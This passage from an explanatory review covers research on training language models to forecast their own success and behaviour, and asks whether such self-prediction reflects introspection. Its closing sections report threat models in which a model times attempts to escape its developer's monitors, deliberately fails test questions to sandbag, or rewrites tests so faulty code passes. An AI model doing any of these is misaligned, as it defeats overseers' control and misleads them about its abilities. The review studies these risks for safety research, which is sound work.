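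In *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to train models' stated confidence. Tan and colleagues explain that this method rewards confidence with the logarithmic score, with a limit on the penalty. Unlike RLCR, it treats accuracy as secondary.

Tan and colleagues compared rewards for training three small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters. The Brier score penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, so if the true chance is 50%, stating 70% brings the same penalty as stating 30%. The researchers also designed rewards that penalise one kind of error more than the other, and the models' confidence generally shifted in the expected direction. Training for correctness alone, which never penalises misstated confidence, produced the most overconfident models. The main exception was Qwen3-4B on one set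 of mathematics problems, where many of its answers were in the wrong format.

The models mostly stayed about as accurate as models trained for correctness alone, provided the reward gave no incentive to fail on purpose. But one such reward, at the cautious end of the range, still led to poor results on a set of hard mathematics problems. A model trained with it solved only 33% of the easier problems in the set, compared with 53% for a model trained for correctness alone.

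### Rewarding a model for giving up

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for choosing a safe alternative, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing its changes. A success earns 1, an error earns 0 and the safe alternative earns a value *c* in between. If the chance of success is *p*, attempting the task earns *p* on average, so the model should choose the safe alternative whenever *p* is below *c*.

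Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to teach models to predict their success. In a maze task with *c* set to 0.4, a small neural network soon learned to head for the safe square every time instead of trying to reach the goal. Once a model almost always gives up, it rarely produces a success for training to reinforce.

Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

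The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model towards solving the task. Language models trained with this method on mathematics were given instructions in the prompt for how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model attempted every problem at the least cautious setting, it answered about 27% of them at the most cautious setting and got about two-thirds of those right.

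They also compared their method with RLCR, using a confidence threshold to decide when the RLCR model should answer. Their models got more problems right and made fewer errors than the RLCR model. But these models could reason about a problem before deciding whether to answer, so the results don't show how well they could have predicted success in advance.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

The reward can also apply to forecasts an agent makes while working through a task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara of the software company SAP scored a Qwen2.5-7B agent's forecast at every step against the attempt's final outcome.

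Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded attempts in three text environments: the simulated household ALFWorld, the text adventure TextWorld and the online shop WebShop. The AUROC of its forecasts rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a statistical predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79–0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two variables, the trained agent's forecasts still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained agent's were close to chance, so training had added some ability to predict success that the two variables can't explain.

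The form of the reward made little difference to how well models ranked attempts by their chance of success. On recorded WebShop attempts, six rewards gave AUROC scores between 0.82 and 0.88, too close to tell apart. Even a reward based on the plain distance between forecast and outcome did well, since exaggerated forecasts can still put attempts in the right order. Without any reward for accurate confidence, the AUROC was 0.56.

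Before training, the spread of the agent's probabilities over possible next tokens predicted success better than its stated confidence in all three environments. In ALFWorld, the spread had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.52 for stated confidence. This suggests that the untrained agent's stated confidence left out useful information that the agent had. After training, stated confidence became the better predictor.

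Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the Brier reward. Each included a small bonus either for forecasts near 50% or for forecasts that differed from the average for the same task. Two also weighted successes and failures equally. A control version rewarded the agent for completing tasks and stating its confidence in the right format, but not for accurate forecasts.

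The table gives results on new tasks. "Early" means the first three steps of an attempt, and the last column shows how often the agent succeeded when its early forecast was among the most confident 10%.

| Training | Attempts that succeeded | Early AUROC | Calibration error, all steps | Success after most confident early forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.419 | 49% |
| Format control | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.429 | 47% |
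| Bonus near 50% | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.115 | 56% |
| Bonus near 50%, equal weight | 19.7% | 0.765 | 0.114 | 61% |
| Bonus for differing forecasts | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.054 | 64% |
| Bonus for differing forecasts, equal weight | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.053 | 66% |

All four versions ranked early steps better than the untrained agent did, and none was clearly worse at completing its tasks. The control barely improved, so the gain probably came from rewarding accurate forecasts rather than from practice at stating them.

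The fall in calibration error, though it looks more impressive than the improvement in ranking, mostly reflects a general drop in confidence. Training lowered the agent's average forecast from about 48% to between 8% and 16%. Successful attempts end sooner than failed ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. An agent that always forecast 5.7% would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.054. The trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054, so across all steps they did little or no better than this constant forecast.

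Early forecasts are a better test, because about 20% of early steps belonged to successful attempts. Always forecasting 20% would give a Brier score of about 0.16. The untrained agent scored 0.229, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157. Even for the best trained agent, about three-quarters of the improvement could have come from learning the success rate alone.

### Which tasks, but not which attempts

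An agent can rank attempts well without being able to tell whether a particular attempt is going well. Suppose it tries two chores six times each. It finds a mug in five attempts but heats an egg correctly in only one. If it predicts an 83% chance of success for every mug attempt and 17% for every egg attempt, its AUROC is 0.83, because most of the successes are mug attempts and most of the failures are egg attempts. But its predictions don't show which mug attempt will fail or which egg attempt will succeed.

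Hathidara separated these two abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.606 on these early comparisons, and the trained versions scored between 0.585 and 0.661. When compared with the untrained agent on the same tasks, all four trained versions did slightly worse, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, and none of the four passed. But each comparison with the untrained agent used only 7 to 13 tasks, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

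The agent did learn to recognise sooner which tasks it would probably fail. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, training raised its AUROC across all tasks from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The untrained agent could already rank tasks fairly well after seeing the results of its first actions, and training did not improve this later judgement much. If a user had let the agent continue with only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on, 36% of attempts would have succeeded without training and 35% to 36% with it.

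The way the agent trains may explain this. It makes six attempts at each task, and on many tasks all six succeed or all six fail. From these tasks, the agent can learn to raise or lower its forecasts for the whole task, but it can learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one only from tasks with mixed results. The agent also has the same information at the first step of every attempt, so it can hardly know at that point which attempt will go better.

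TextWorld was a partial exception. Training improved the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over whole attempts. The trained agent's average over the first three steps was still only 0.51, which is close to guessing.

The cause of the TextWorld improvement is also unclear. Before training, the agent sometimes failed to state its confidence in the right format. Training corrected this and so changed which forecasts Hathidara could score. A control that learned only the format didn't settle whether the improvement came from the corrected format or from the reward for accurate forecasts. The agent also got better at the game, completing 26% of its attempts after training, up from 15%.

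### Would it work for larger models and harder tasks?

The evidence on larger models is limited. Yang and colleagues and Hathidara trained models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues trained one with 7 billion. When Hathidara trained a 14-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, its AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the difference could be due to chance.

Larger models have room to improve. Yang and colleagues also tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, without this training, on the mathematics problems. Every model they tested, including these, chose to solve more problems than it answered correctly. The training might be harder to apply to larger models, though, because its warm-up stage relies on problems for which a model sometimes chooses "solve" and sometimes "delegate". Among the Qwen models, the smallest made mixed choices on 544 of the 2,260 training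 problems, but the largest did so on only 148. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger OLMo2 model made mixed choices on 2,035 problems.

Hathidara trained each live version only once, so the differences between the four rewards may be due to chance. For the recorded WebShop attempts, two runs of GRPO with the same reward gave AUROC scores of 0.61 and 0.68. A related method, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group, gave 0.80 and 0.88. The training method could therefore affect forecast accuracy more than the choice of reward does.

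All of this training needs outcomes that a program can grade, such as a correct answer or a completed chore, and it needs enough successes. Hathidara trained an agent live in WebShop, but it succeeded in only 1.6% of its attempts on new tasks, too few to show whether it had learned to tell good attempts from bad ones. Software repairs come with automatic tests, and leading models complete enough repairs to provide both successes and failures. But these studies didn't train models to forecast their success on them.

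## Does the training carry over to other questions, and is the result introspection?

Reinforcement learning taught small models to predict which short problems they could solve. If it also taught them to introspect, they should have become better at answering other questions about themselves, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer. Zeng and colleagues tested models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, then trained three models on questions like these.

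### Nine questions about one's own behaviour

| Question type | What the model must state | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer change | Whether a certain edit to the prompt would change its answer | Yes or no |
| Chance of change | How likely the edit is to change its answer | Probability |
| Strongest edit | Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | A, B or C |
| Strongest part | Which of three parts of the prompt would change its answer most if removed | A, B or C |
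| Proposed edit | A small edit that would change its answer | Text |
| Own output | What it would write in reply to a prompt | Text |
| Output feature | How often its replies would have a certain feature, such as a loop in a program | Probability |
| Own accuracy | How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability |
| Earlier confidence | How confident it was when it answered before | Probability |

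The test prompts came from four collections: school mathematics, short programming problems, possibly harmful requests, and questions that test for social stereotypes. For most question types, the researchers ran the model several times to see what it did, then asked it in a separate conversation about its behaviour. When a question asked the model to propose an edit, they ran the model on that edit.

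The own-accuracy question differs from ordinary capability prediction because the prompt usually reveals the correct answer, and the model has to predict whether it would have given that answer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 replied "not enough information" in all five attempts at a stereotype question, but the official answer was a different option. When shown the official answer, the model recognised that it might lean towards "not enough information", but still gave itself a 60% chance of being right.

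Choices score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Probabilities score 1 minus the squared error, so Opus got 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for a forecast that was badly wrong. To correct for such generous scores, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy predictor:

skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

The dummy is based only on the model's overall behavior, so it gives the most common answer or the average probability for every example. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, the dummy scores 0.95 by always answering "no", and a model that also scores 0.95 has a skill of 0.

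A perfect model would have a skill of only 0.05 in this case, so the highest possible skill depends on the question. For the two types that require text, the dummy scores 0 and any partial success counts as skill. These differences make it hard to compare skill between question types. Of the 18 models tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147.

### Denying the effect of a misleading sentence

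One of the study's examples is a school arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the model must add their weights. Alex weighs 498 pounds, so the total is 623. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got this right. The researchers then added a misleading sentence to the prompt: "In this dataset, Alex's recorded weight is 497 lb." GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini did so in all ten.

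In a separate conversation, the researchers showed each model both versions of the problem and asked whether its final answer would differ. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 said it wouldn't. GPT-5.5 explained that it would still calculate Alex's weight from Grace's, which it had done only once in ten attempts. The models had noticed the contradiction while solving the problem, but they usually treated the added sentence as a correction. Claude's prediction counted as correct because the researchers went by the most common answer, and Claude had switched to 622 in only three of ten attempts.

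GPT-5.5 and Gemini seem to have predicted what a careful solver should do. The researchers may have encouraged this by showing the two versions side by side, which draws attention to the contradiction. They chose this problem as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

Opus made a similar mistake about a jigsaw puzzle problem. The prompt ended with an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested, but Opus ignored it and answered one hour in all five attempts. When asked which part of the prompt would change its answer most if removed, Opus chose that instruction. Removing it did not change the answer, but removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, usually to 60.

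### What reinforcement learning improved

Zeng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on examples from roughly 100 public datasets, none of which appeared in the test. A second language model suggested edits to the prompts, and the researchers ran the model they were training to see whether each edit changed its answer. The reward was up to 1 for accuracy, plus 0.5 for following the required format.

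The table shows each model's skill before and after training on a mixture of question types.

| Question type | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | GPT-OSS: before | GPT-OSS: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer change | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Chance of change | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Strongest edit | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
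| Strongest part | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Proposed edit | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Own output | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Output feature | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Own accuracy | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Earlier confidence | −0.26 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| **Average** | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

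All three averages rose, but they depend heavily on the proposed-edit and own-output questions, where the dummy scores 0. Across the other seven question types, each trained model's average skill is almost exactly 0. Llama gained the most on these seven, but it started at −0.10 and only reached the level of a predictor that ignores the example.

The dummy has an advantage because it uses the actual rate at which the model's answers change. A model that ranks examples well but is badly calibrated can still do worse than the dummy, so a worse score doesn't mean the model has no information about individual examples.

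Some of the improvement came from learning to answer in the right format. GPT-OSS sometimes used up its token allowance while reasoning and never gave an answer, which earned no reward. This happened on the first recorded attempt in seven of its 12 training runs, but by the end every run produced readable answers. Zeng and colleagues estimated that more accurate answers accounted for 38% of the rise in GPT-OSS's raw score, 45% of Llama's and 88% of Qwen's, though Qwen improved the least. The rest came from more readable answers.

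The researchers labelled most of the training questions only once, based on the model's behaviour before training. When they updated the labels during training to match the model's current behaviour, its predictions didn't improve. They think this is because the training changed the models' behaviour very little.

### How far the improvement spread

Zeng and colleagues also trained models on one question type at a time and tested them on all nine. GPT-OSS improved most on average when trained only on questions about its own accuracy. Its average skill rose from 0.08 to 0.14, but its skill at predicting its own accuracy fell from 0.01 to −0.03. It may have improved on almost all the other question types because it learned to finish its answers.

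Llama also improved unevenly. Training on the strongest-part question raised its skill at choosing the strongest edit from −0.06 to 0.15, while training directly on the strongest-edit question raised it only to 0.07. But the strongest-part training hardly improved Llama's skill at the strongest-part question itself, which moved from −0.03 to 0.00.

Supervised fine-tuning carried over much less well. After fine-tuning on the chance-of-change question alone, Llama predicted new examples from the training datasets reasonably well (AUROC 0.73) but often answered other types of question with gibberish. Its average skill across the nine types fell from −0.01 to −0.07, whereas reinforcement learning on the same question raised it to 0.07.

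Llama's average fell further, to −0.11, when reinforcement learning was added after the fine-tuning. Qwen's average, which had dropped from 0.11 to −0.02 after fine-tuning, recovered to 0.10. Qwen did better with reinforcement learning alone, which raised its average to 0.13.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on longer conversations, in which a second language model played the user and simulated tool results. Each conversation tested for a behaviour such as self-preservation. The researchers changed something partway through, reran the rest of the conversation and had a judge score the model's behaviour from 1 to 10. The model being trained had to predict this score without seeing the full conversation.

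This training improved GPT-OSS and Llama on the nine shorter question types but made Qwen worse. The study interprets the gains as evidence that training on harder conversations can sometimes transfer. Better formatting could also explain the gains, since it had helped GPT-OSS and Llama more than Qwen in the main experiment. The study didn't separate the two effects here.

### Predicting the effects of edits to real conversations

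Zeng and colleagues took most of their test edits from a short list they had written. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in replies to real users' prompts. A language model acting as an investigator picked out a strange reply, generated possible causes and tested them by editing the prompt.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, usually implying that the values stopped at about 10. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma misstated it in only one of 30. The original names had apparently misled Gemma, although it had worked through the arithmetic correctly.

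Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer was "yes" if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it had changed it by at most 15. They then fine-tuned two models on questions about the models' own behaviour, using about 37,000 questions for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

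Next, they asked the models whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer, a kind of question that hadn't appeared in training. Some hints were users' opinions about a personal dispute, and others suggested an answer to an exam question. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, but in half the cases it would have given that answer anyway. The table shows how often each model predicted a change. The rows for Claude Opus 4.8 show its predictions about the Qwen models after reading the same conversations.

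| Predictor | Opinions: hint mattered | Opinions: hint didn't matter | Exams: hint mattered | Exams: hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

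Training helped both models. Before it, the smaller model predicted a change almost every time, and the larger one rarely did. Afterwards, the smaller model beat Opus on the opinion questions but did worse than Opus on the exam questions. The larger model still missed most cases where an opinion had changed its answer.

The training also carried over to new investigations, including some based on artificial conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On these, the trained models' AUROCs were within 0.03 of Opus's. Opus had no training on the Qwen models' behaviour and only read the conversations.

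Fine-tuning may carry over to new subjects more easily than to new answer formats, which would reconcile this result with Zeng and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning doesn't transfer. Karvonen and colleagues changed the subject in their tests but kept the same yes-or-no form. Zeng and colleagues asked for very different kinds of answer, and their fine-tuned models failed on those.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to other models, which used them to predict the effects of edits. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. The trained models confidently described specific edits that would change their behaviour, but were often wrong.

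### Reporting the weights behind a decision

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini random preferences, such as caring a lot about natural light and only a little about ceiling height when choosing between two flats. They then asked the models to report these preferences, which are less visible than an answer.

They first invented 100 characters, each with a different type of decision to make. A model might choose between flats for Macbeth and between refrigerators for Thor. Each decision involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned.

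When the models were asked to state these weights without making a choice, their reports correlated moderately with the weights their choices revealed (0.54 and 0.50). For the original models, which had not been trained on the characters' choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. Because the weights were random, the trained models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually like.

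The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't given the models. For 100 new characters, whose tastes the models had to imagine, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

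Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might also have taught a model to describe Macbeth as caring about natural light. The training would then explain both the choices and the description, without the model needing to examine how it chose. For the new characters, a general idea of what such people want could guide both the choices and the descriptions.

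The original models are also weak outside observers, because they never saw the choices. An observer with the same 5,000 choices could estimate the weights statistically, as the researchers did with later choices. The random weights that generated the training choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the models learned. An outsider who accurately recovered those random weights would therefore be more accurate than the models' own reports, even after training.

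### Could another model do as well?

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models trained on the chance-of-change question predict their own behaviour better than other models do. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But in a second pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model predicted itself better than the other did. On Qwen's behaviour, Qwen had a skill of 0.129 and GPT-OSS 0.067. On GPT-OSS's behaviour, GPT-OSS scored 0.125 and Qwen 0.085.

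The first result shows that a model's access to itself, if it has any, can matter less than general ability. Qwen started out much more skilled than Llama, so it could have won even if Llama had some private information about itself. In the second pair, general ability can't explain why each model won at predicting its own behaviour, but the similarity between the predictor and the model it predicts still could, as in Binder and colleagues' original test.

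Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison more even by training both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, and separately on the same number about Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Because a model is more similar to itself than to another model, it should have had an advantage in predicting itself, so this is fairly strong evidence that any private information helped little in this experiment.

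They also gave Opus one of three tools for reading a model's activations. Opus predicted the effects of edits with an AUROC of 0.814 when it saw only Gemma's conversations, and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it had one of the tools. The tools' output often described the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but it almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The activations may lack this information, or the tools may have failed to extract it.

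Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find an own-model advantage. They trained models to describe what a model's internal features represent, the effect of removing part of the input, and the effect of activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations to see how its output changes. In all three cases, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable.

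In this study, only the explaining model was trained, and the model it described stayed fixed. A model that explained "itself" was therefore describing its own copy from before the training. Li and colleagues also found that models were better at explaining the features of models more similar to them. This suggests that shared internal representations help. A model shares more of these with its earlier copy than with any other model, but a nearly identical model might explain that copy just as well.

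The disagreement is hard to explain, because Li and colleagues found an advantage on questions about hints even with the same two models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that own-model advantages may be fragile and appear only in some experiments, or that a model may have to learn how it generally behaves before it can use private information. It could learn this quickly for one narrow type of question, but might need more training for the varied behaviour in real conversations.

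In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps someone predict its answers to related questions. They then replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every model family they tested. For models that reason before answering, this advantage might come from seeing their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way, also had an advantage.

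However, the replacement explanations always came from a different model family, so similarity could account for this result too. A model outperforming a near twin, like those Song and colleagues used, after both were trained on the same record of behaviour would be much better evidence of privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, still calls privileged access a hypothesis.

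### Does it matter whether the model is introspecting?

One view is that it doesn't matter whether a model introspects, as long as its predictions are right. Zeng and colleagues take this approach when they score self-modelling by accuracy alone. Someone deciding whether to assign a repair to an agent needs an accurate forecast of whether it will succeed, and the forecast is just as useful if the agent reached it by recognising a hard type of problem.

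A model can also be a convenient forecaster of itself without having any private information, because it has already read the task and developers don't have to run a second model. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict itself about as well as Opus 4.8 could predict it from the same conversations. Developers might well prefer the small model's forecast to paying for one from Opus, even though Opus needed no special training.

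The opposing view is that training a model to predict itself has a special benefit only if the model has privileged access, meaning it can use information about itself that others lack. Otherwise, a separate predictor would work just as well and might be easier to manage. Developers can train a separate predictor without changing the model that does the work, so the training can't damage that model's abilities. The predictor also can't improve its score by making the attempt fail. One predictor could cover several models and learn from all their records, much as Qwen learned to judge Llama's answers better than Llama did.

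The objection is strongest when nobody can check a model's reports, as with the reports of pain that interested Perez and Long. A model trained as they proposed could learn to answer the checkable questions from patterns in its behaviour, and so have no relevant information about pain. Its accuracy on those questions would then give us little reason to believe its reports of pain. This would remain true even if the training carried over to many kinds of checkable question, if the model could answer all of them from behavioural patterns.

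Capability prediction depends less on introspection, because people can check the forecasts against whether the model succeeds at the task, and stop using them if they are poor. But since forecasts can be accurate without introspection, their accuracy provides little evidence that a model is introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues distinguish between knowing whether an answer is right and knowing the process that produced it. A model can judge an answer by rereading it or using common sense, without knowing that process.

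Privileged access would be most useful for forecasting when there is no good record to learn from. An outside predictor that had never seen a model attempt a certain kind of task would have to guess from similar tasks or models, but the model itself might have an internal sign that it remembered the relevant facts. Ashuach and colleagues found a small private signal of this kind for factual questions but none for mathematics. Asking the model may therefore add more when success depends on recalling an obscure fact than when it depends on solving an equation.

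## Would better self-prediction make models safer?

Accurate forecasts of its own performance could make a model safer, whether or not they come from introspection. They could also make it more dangerous, because a model that can predict its failures can choose harmful acts that are more likely to succeed. Researchers have tested parts of both arguments, but much of each is still speculative.

### Declining, asking for help and handing over

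Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database, and the last step deletes the originals. If the agent can predict that it has only a 30% chance of success, it can decline, ask an engineer for help or hand the job to a stronger model while the originals still exist. Barkan and colleagues point out that even a harmless failure on a long task wastes time that could have gone to something else.

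Handing over tasks is the best-tested of these benefits, because Yang and colleagues ran experiments on delegation. But those experiments used mathematics problems, where a wrong answer does little damage, so they don't show how the training would work where failure would do serious harm.

Agents also have to decide when to rely on their own abilities and when to use a tool such as a search engine. An agent that decides badly may look up what it already knows, or answer from memory when it should have checked. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark for this decision, found that all the models tested made much worse decisions on tasks that relied on their own abilities.

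A good forecast helps only if the model acts on it. In the contracts experiment, models' decisions mostly followed their forecasts. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) found that reasoning models sometimes expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then answered confidently. Developers may therefore have to reward models for declining tasks they expect to fail, as well as for forecasting accurately.

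### Asking a model about its weaknesses

Before releasing a model, a developer could also ask it what it is bad at. Binder, Chua and colleagues, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, suggest that asking a model about itself could replace some of the painstaking work of analysing its internal workings. A developer could, for example, ask the model to predict how well it would do on 10,000 tasks, then test it first on those where it expects to do worst. This would miss any weakness the model doesn't know about. Such weaknesses may be the most dangerous, because the model will attempt the tasks with confidence. The developer would therefore still need to test some tasks chosen at random.

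Zeng and colleagues tried using a model's self-reports to improve its instructions. In one trial, they had a version of GPT-OSS-20B, which they had trained to predict its own outputs, rate the wordiness of other assistants' answers from 0 to 4. It then compared its ratings with the correct ones and wrote an explanation of its mistakes, which a second model used to rewrite the instructions. The explanation helped the second model recognize that the instructions were for judging helpfulness instead of wordiness. But the first model also wrote that a 4 meant "very concise", which the second model rejected because the correct ratings contradicted it.

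Zeng and colleagues conclude that self-reports can suggest useful hypotheses, but that the effects so far are small and depend on the setting. They advise checking every report before acting on it, because an unreliable report can be worse than having no report.

Accurate reports can also help attackers. If a model explains why it refused a harmful request, its developer can learn how well its safeguards work, but Zeng and colleagues warn that an attacker can use the same explanation to write a prompt that gets past the safeguards.

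### Better thinking in general

A broader argument for safety covers all the skills people use to manage their thinking, such as noticing doubt, double-checking a step or stopping to try another approach. A model with these skills should make fewer mistakes and might behave more consistently. For example, a coding agent might be about to rewrite the tests so that its faulty program passes. If it first compared this plan with its instructions, it might recognise that the plan goes against them, much as people catch themselves before acting on an angry impulse.

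These skills could also help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers plan to use models for this research, and a model that flatters its users or writes convincing but wrong arguments could persuade them that a flawed plan is safe. A model that looked for errors in its own arguments would be a better research assistant.

The argument assumes that the model's goals are already mostly good, since better metacognition would help a model pursue bad goals too. Better metacognition would also make models more capable in general, which could leave less time for safety work. The earlier comparison of human and model reasoning supports the claim that models lack some metacognitive skills, but it didn't measure whether improving them would help alignment.

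Predicting success is only one of these skills, and training it might not improve the others. For example, the coding agent could correctly predict a 99% chance of passing the tests because it plans to rewrite them.

### Choosing when to do harm

In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a 2025 forum post that preceded their paper, Barkan and colleagues explain how self-knowledge could increase risk. They describe three threat models, or simplified accounts of how an AI system could cause harm, and use language models' forecasts on BigCodeBench to estimate how much self-knowledge would help the system in each.

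The first is acquiring resources. An agent doing paid work where failure costs money earns more if it can tell which jobs it will complete. The agent or its user could then use that money for any purpose. Barkan and colleagues' paper adds the example of a cyberattack, where a failed step can alert the victim.

The second is escaping control. Suppose a model wants to copy itself out of its developer's computers, and monitors watch its work. It sometimes comes across a weakness in the monitoring that it might be able to exploit. If the monitors catch a failed attempt, the developer shuts the model down. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that the monitors catch a failed one. If the model stays in use long enough, it will eventually either escape or get caught, and

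chance of escaping = s / (s + d(1 − s))

If the monitors catch every failure, the chance of escaping is *s*. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts then has a 10% chance of escaping. If waiting for the opportunities it is most confident about raises its success rate to 20%, its chance of escaping doubles, although its abilities haven't changed. In Barkan and colleagues' calculations, many models had roughly twice the chance of a model that chose at random. These estimates are very uncertain because they depend only on the tasks each model was most confident about.

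The third threat model is sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability, perhaps to avoid restrictions on more capable models. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 test questions but believes it can solve 90. Aiming for a score of 45, it tries on a random half of the questions and fails the rest on purpose. It scores only about 30, which may look suspicious.

Barkan and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4.1's score as the target. Every model's simulated score fell well below Llama Scout's real score, the lowest of any model they tested. But a model can't overestimate itself on a test where it can solve every question, so they recommend including extremely hard questions. Overconfidence also offers little protection if a person helps the model reach its target.

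Sandbagging in this simulation depends on calibration. Training that lowered a model's average confidence to a realistic level could therefore help it sandbag, even if the model became no better at predicting which questions it would get right.

In all three cases, the models only forecast their success on ordinary Python problems. None of them tried to escape or sandbag, and the researchers instead calculated what would happen if a model acted on its forecasts. Python problems are a particularly poor test of whether a model could escape control, since they don't measure whether it can hide what its code does. After the researchers adjusted for differences in ability, more capable models posed no greater risk, except that newer Claude models came closer to their sandbagging targets. The newest Claude model in the post was Opus 4, so the results may not hold for current models.

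### What correcting overconfidence changes

Barkan and colleagues distinguish between an agent that trusts its own estimates and one that corrects for its overconfidence. If each job can earn or lose $1, as in the contracts experiment, the first agent accepts any job that it thinks it has more than a 50% chance of completing successfully. The second starts with the same estimates but sets its cut-off based on its actual record, so it might accept only jobs that it rates above 95%.

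In the calculations, each model could do half the jobs. If GPT-4.1 had taken its forecasts at face value, it would have accepted every job, failed half of them and made no profit. With the best cut-off for accepting jobs, it would have made about 10 cents per job, compared with 50 cents for a perfect forecaster.

An agent can't use the correction to identify easier jobs if its forecasts don't already distinguish them from harder ones. In the invented example below, each agent receives 100 jobs and can complete 40 of them.

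| Agent | Original forecasts | Profit at face value | Corrected forecasts | Profit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell jobs apart | 80% for all 100 | −$20 | 40% for all 100 | $0 |
| Can partly tell them apart | 90% for 50, 70% for 50 | −$20 | 60% for 50, 20% for 50 | +$10 |

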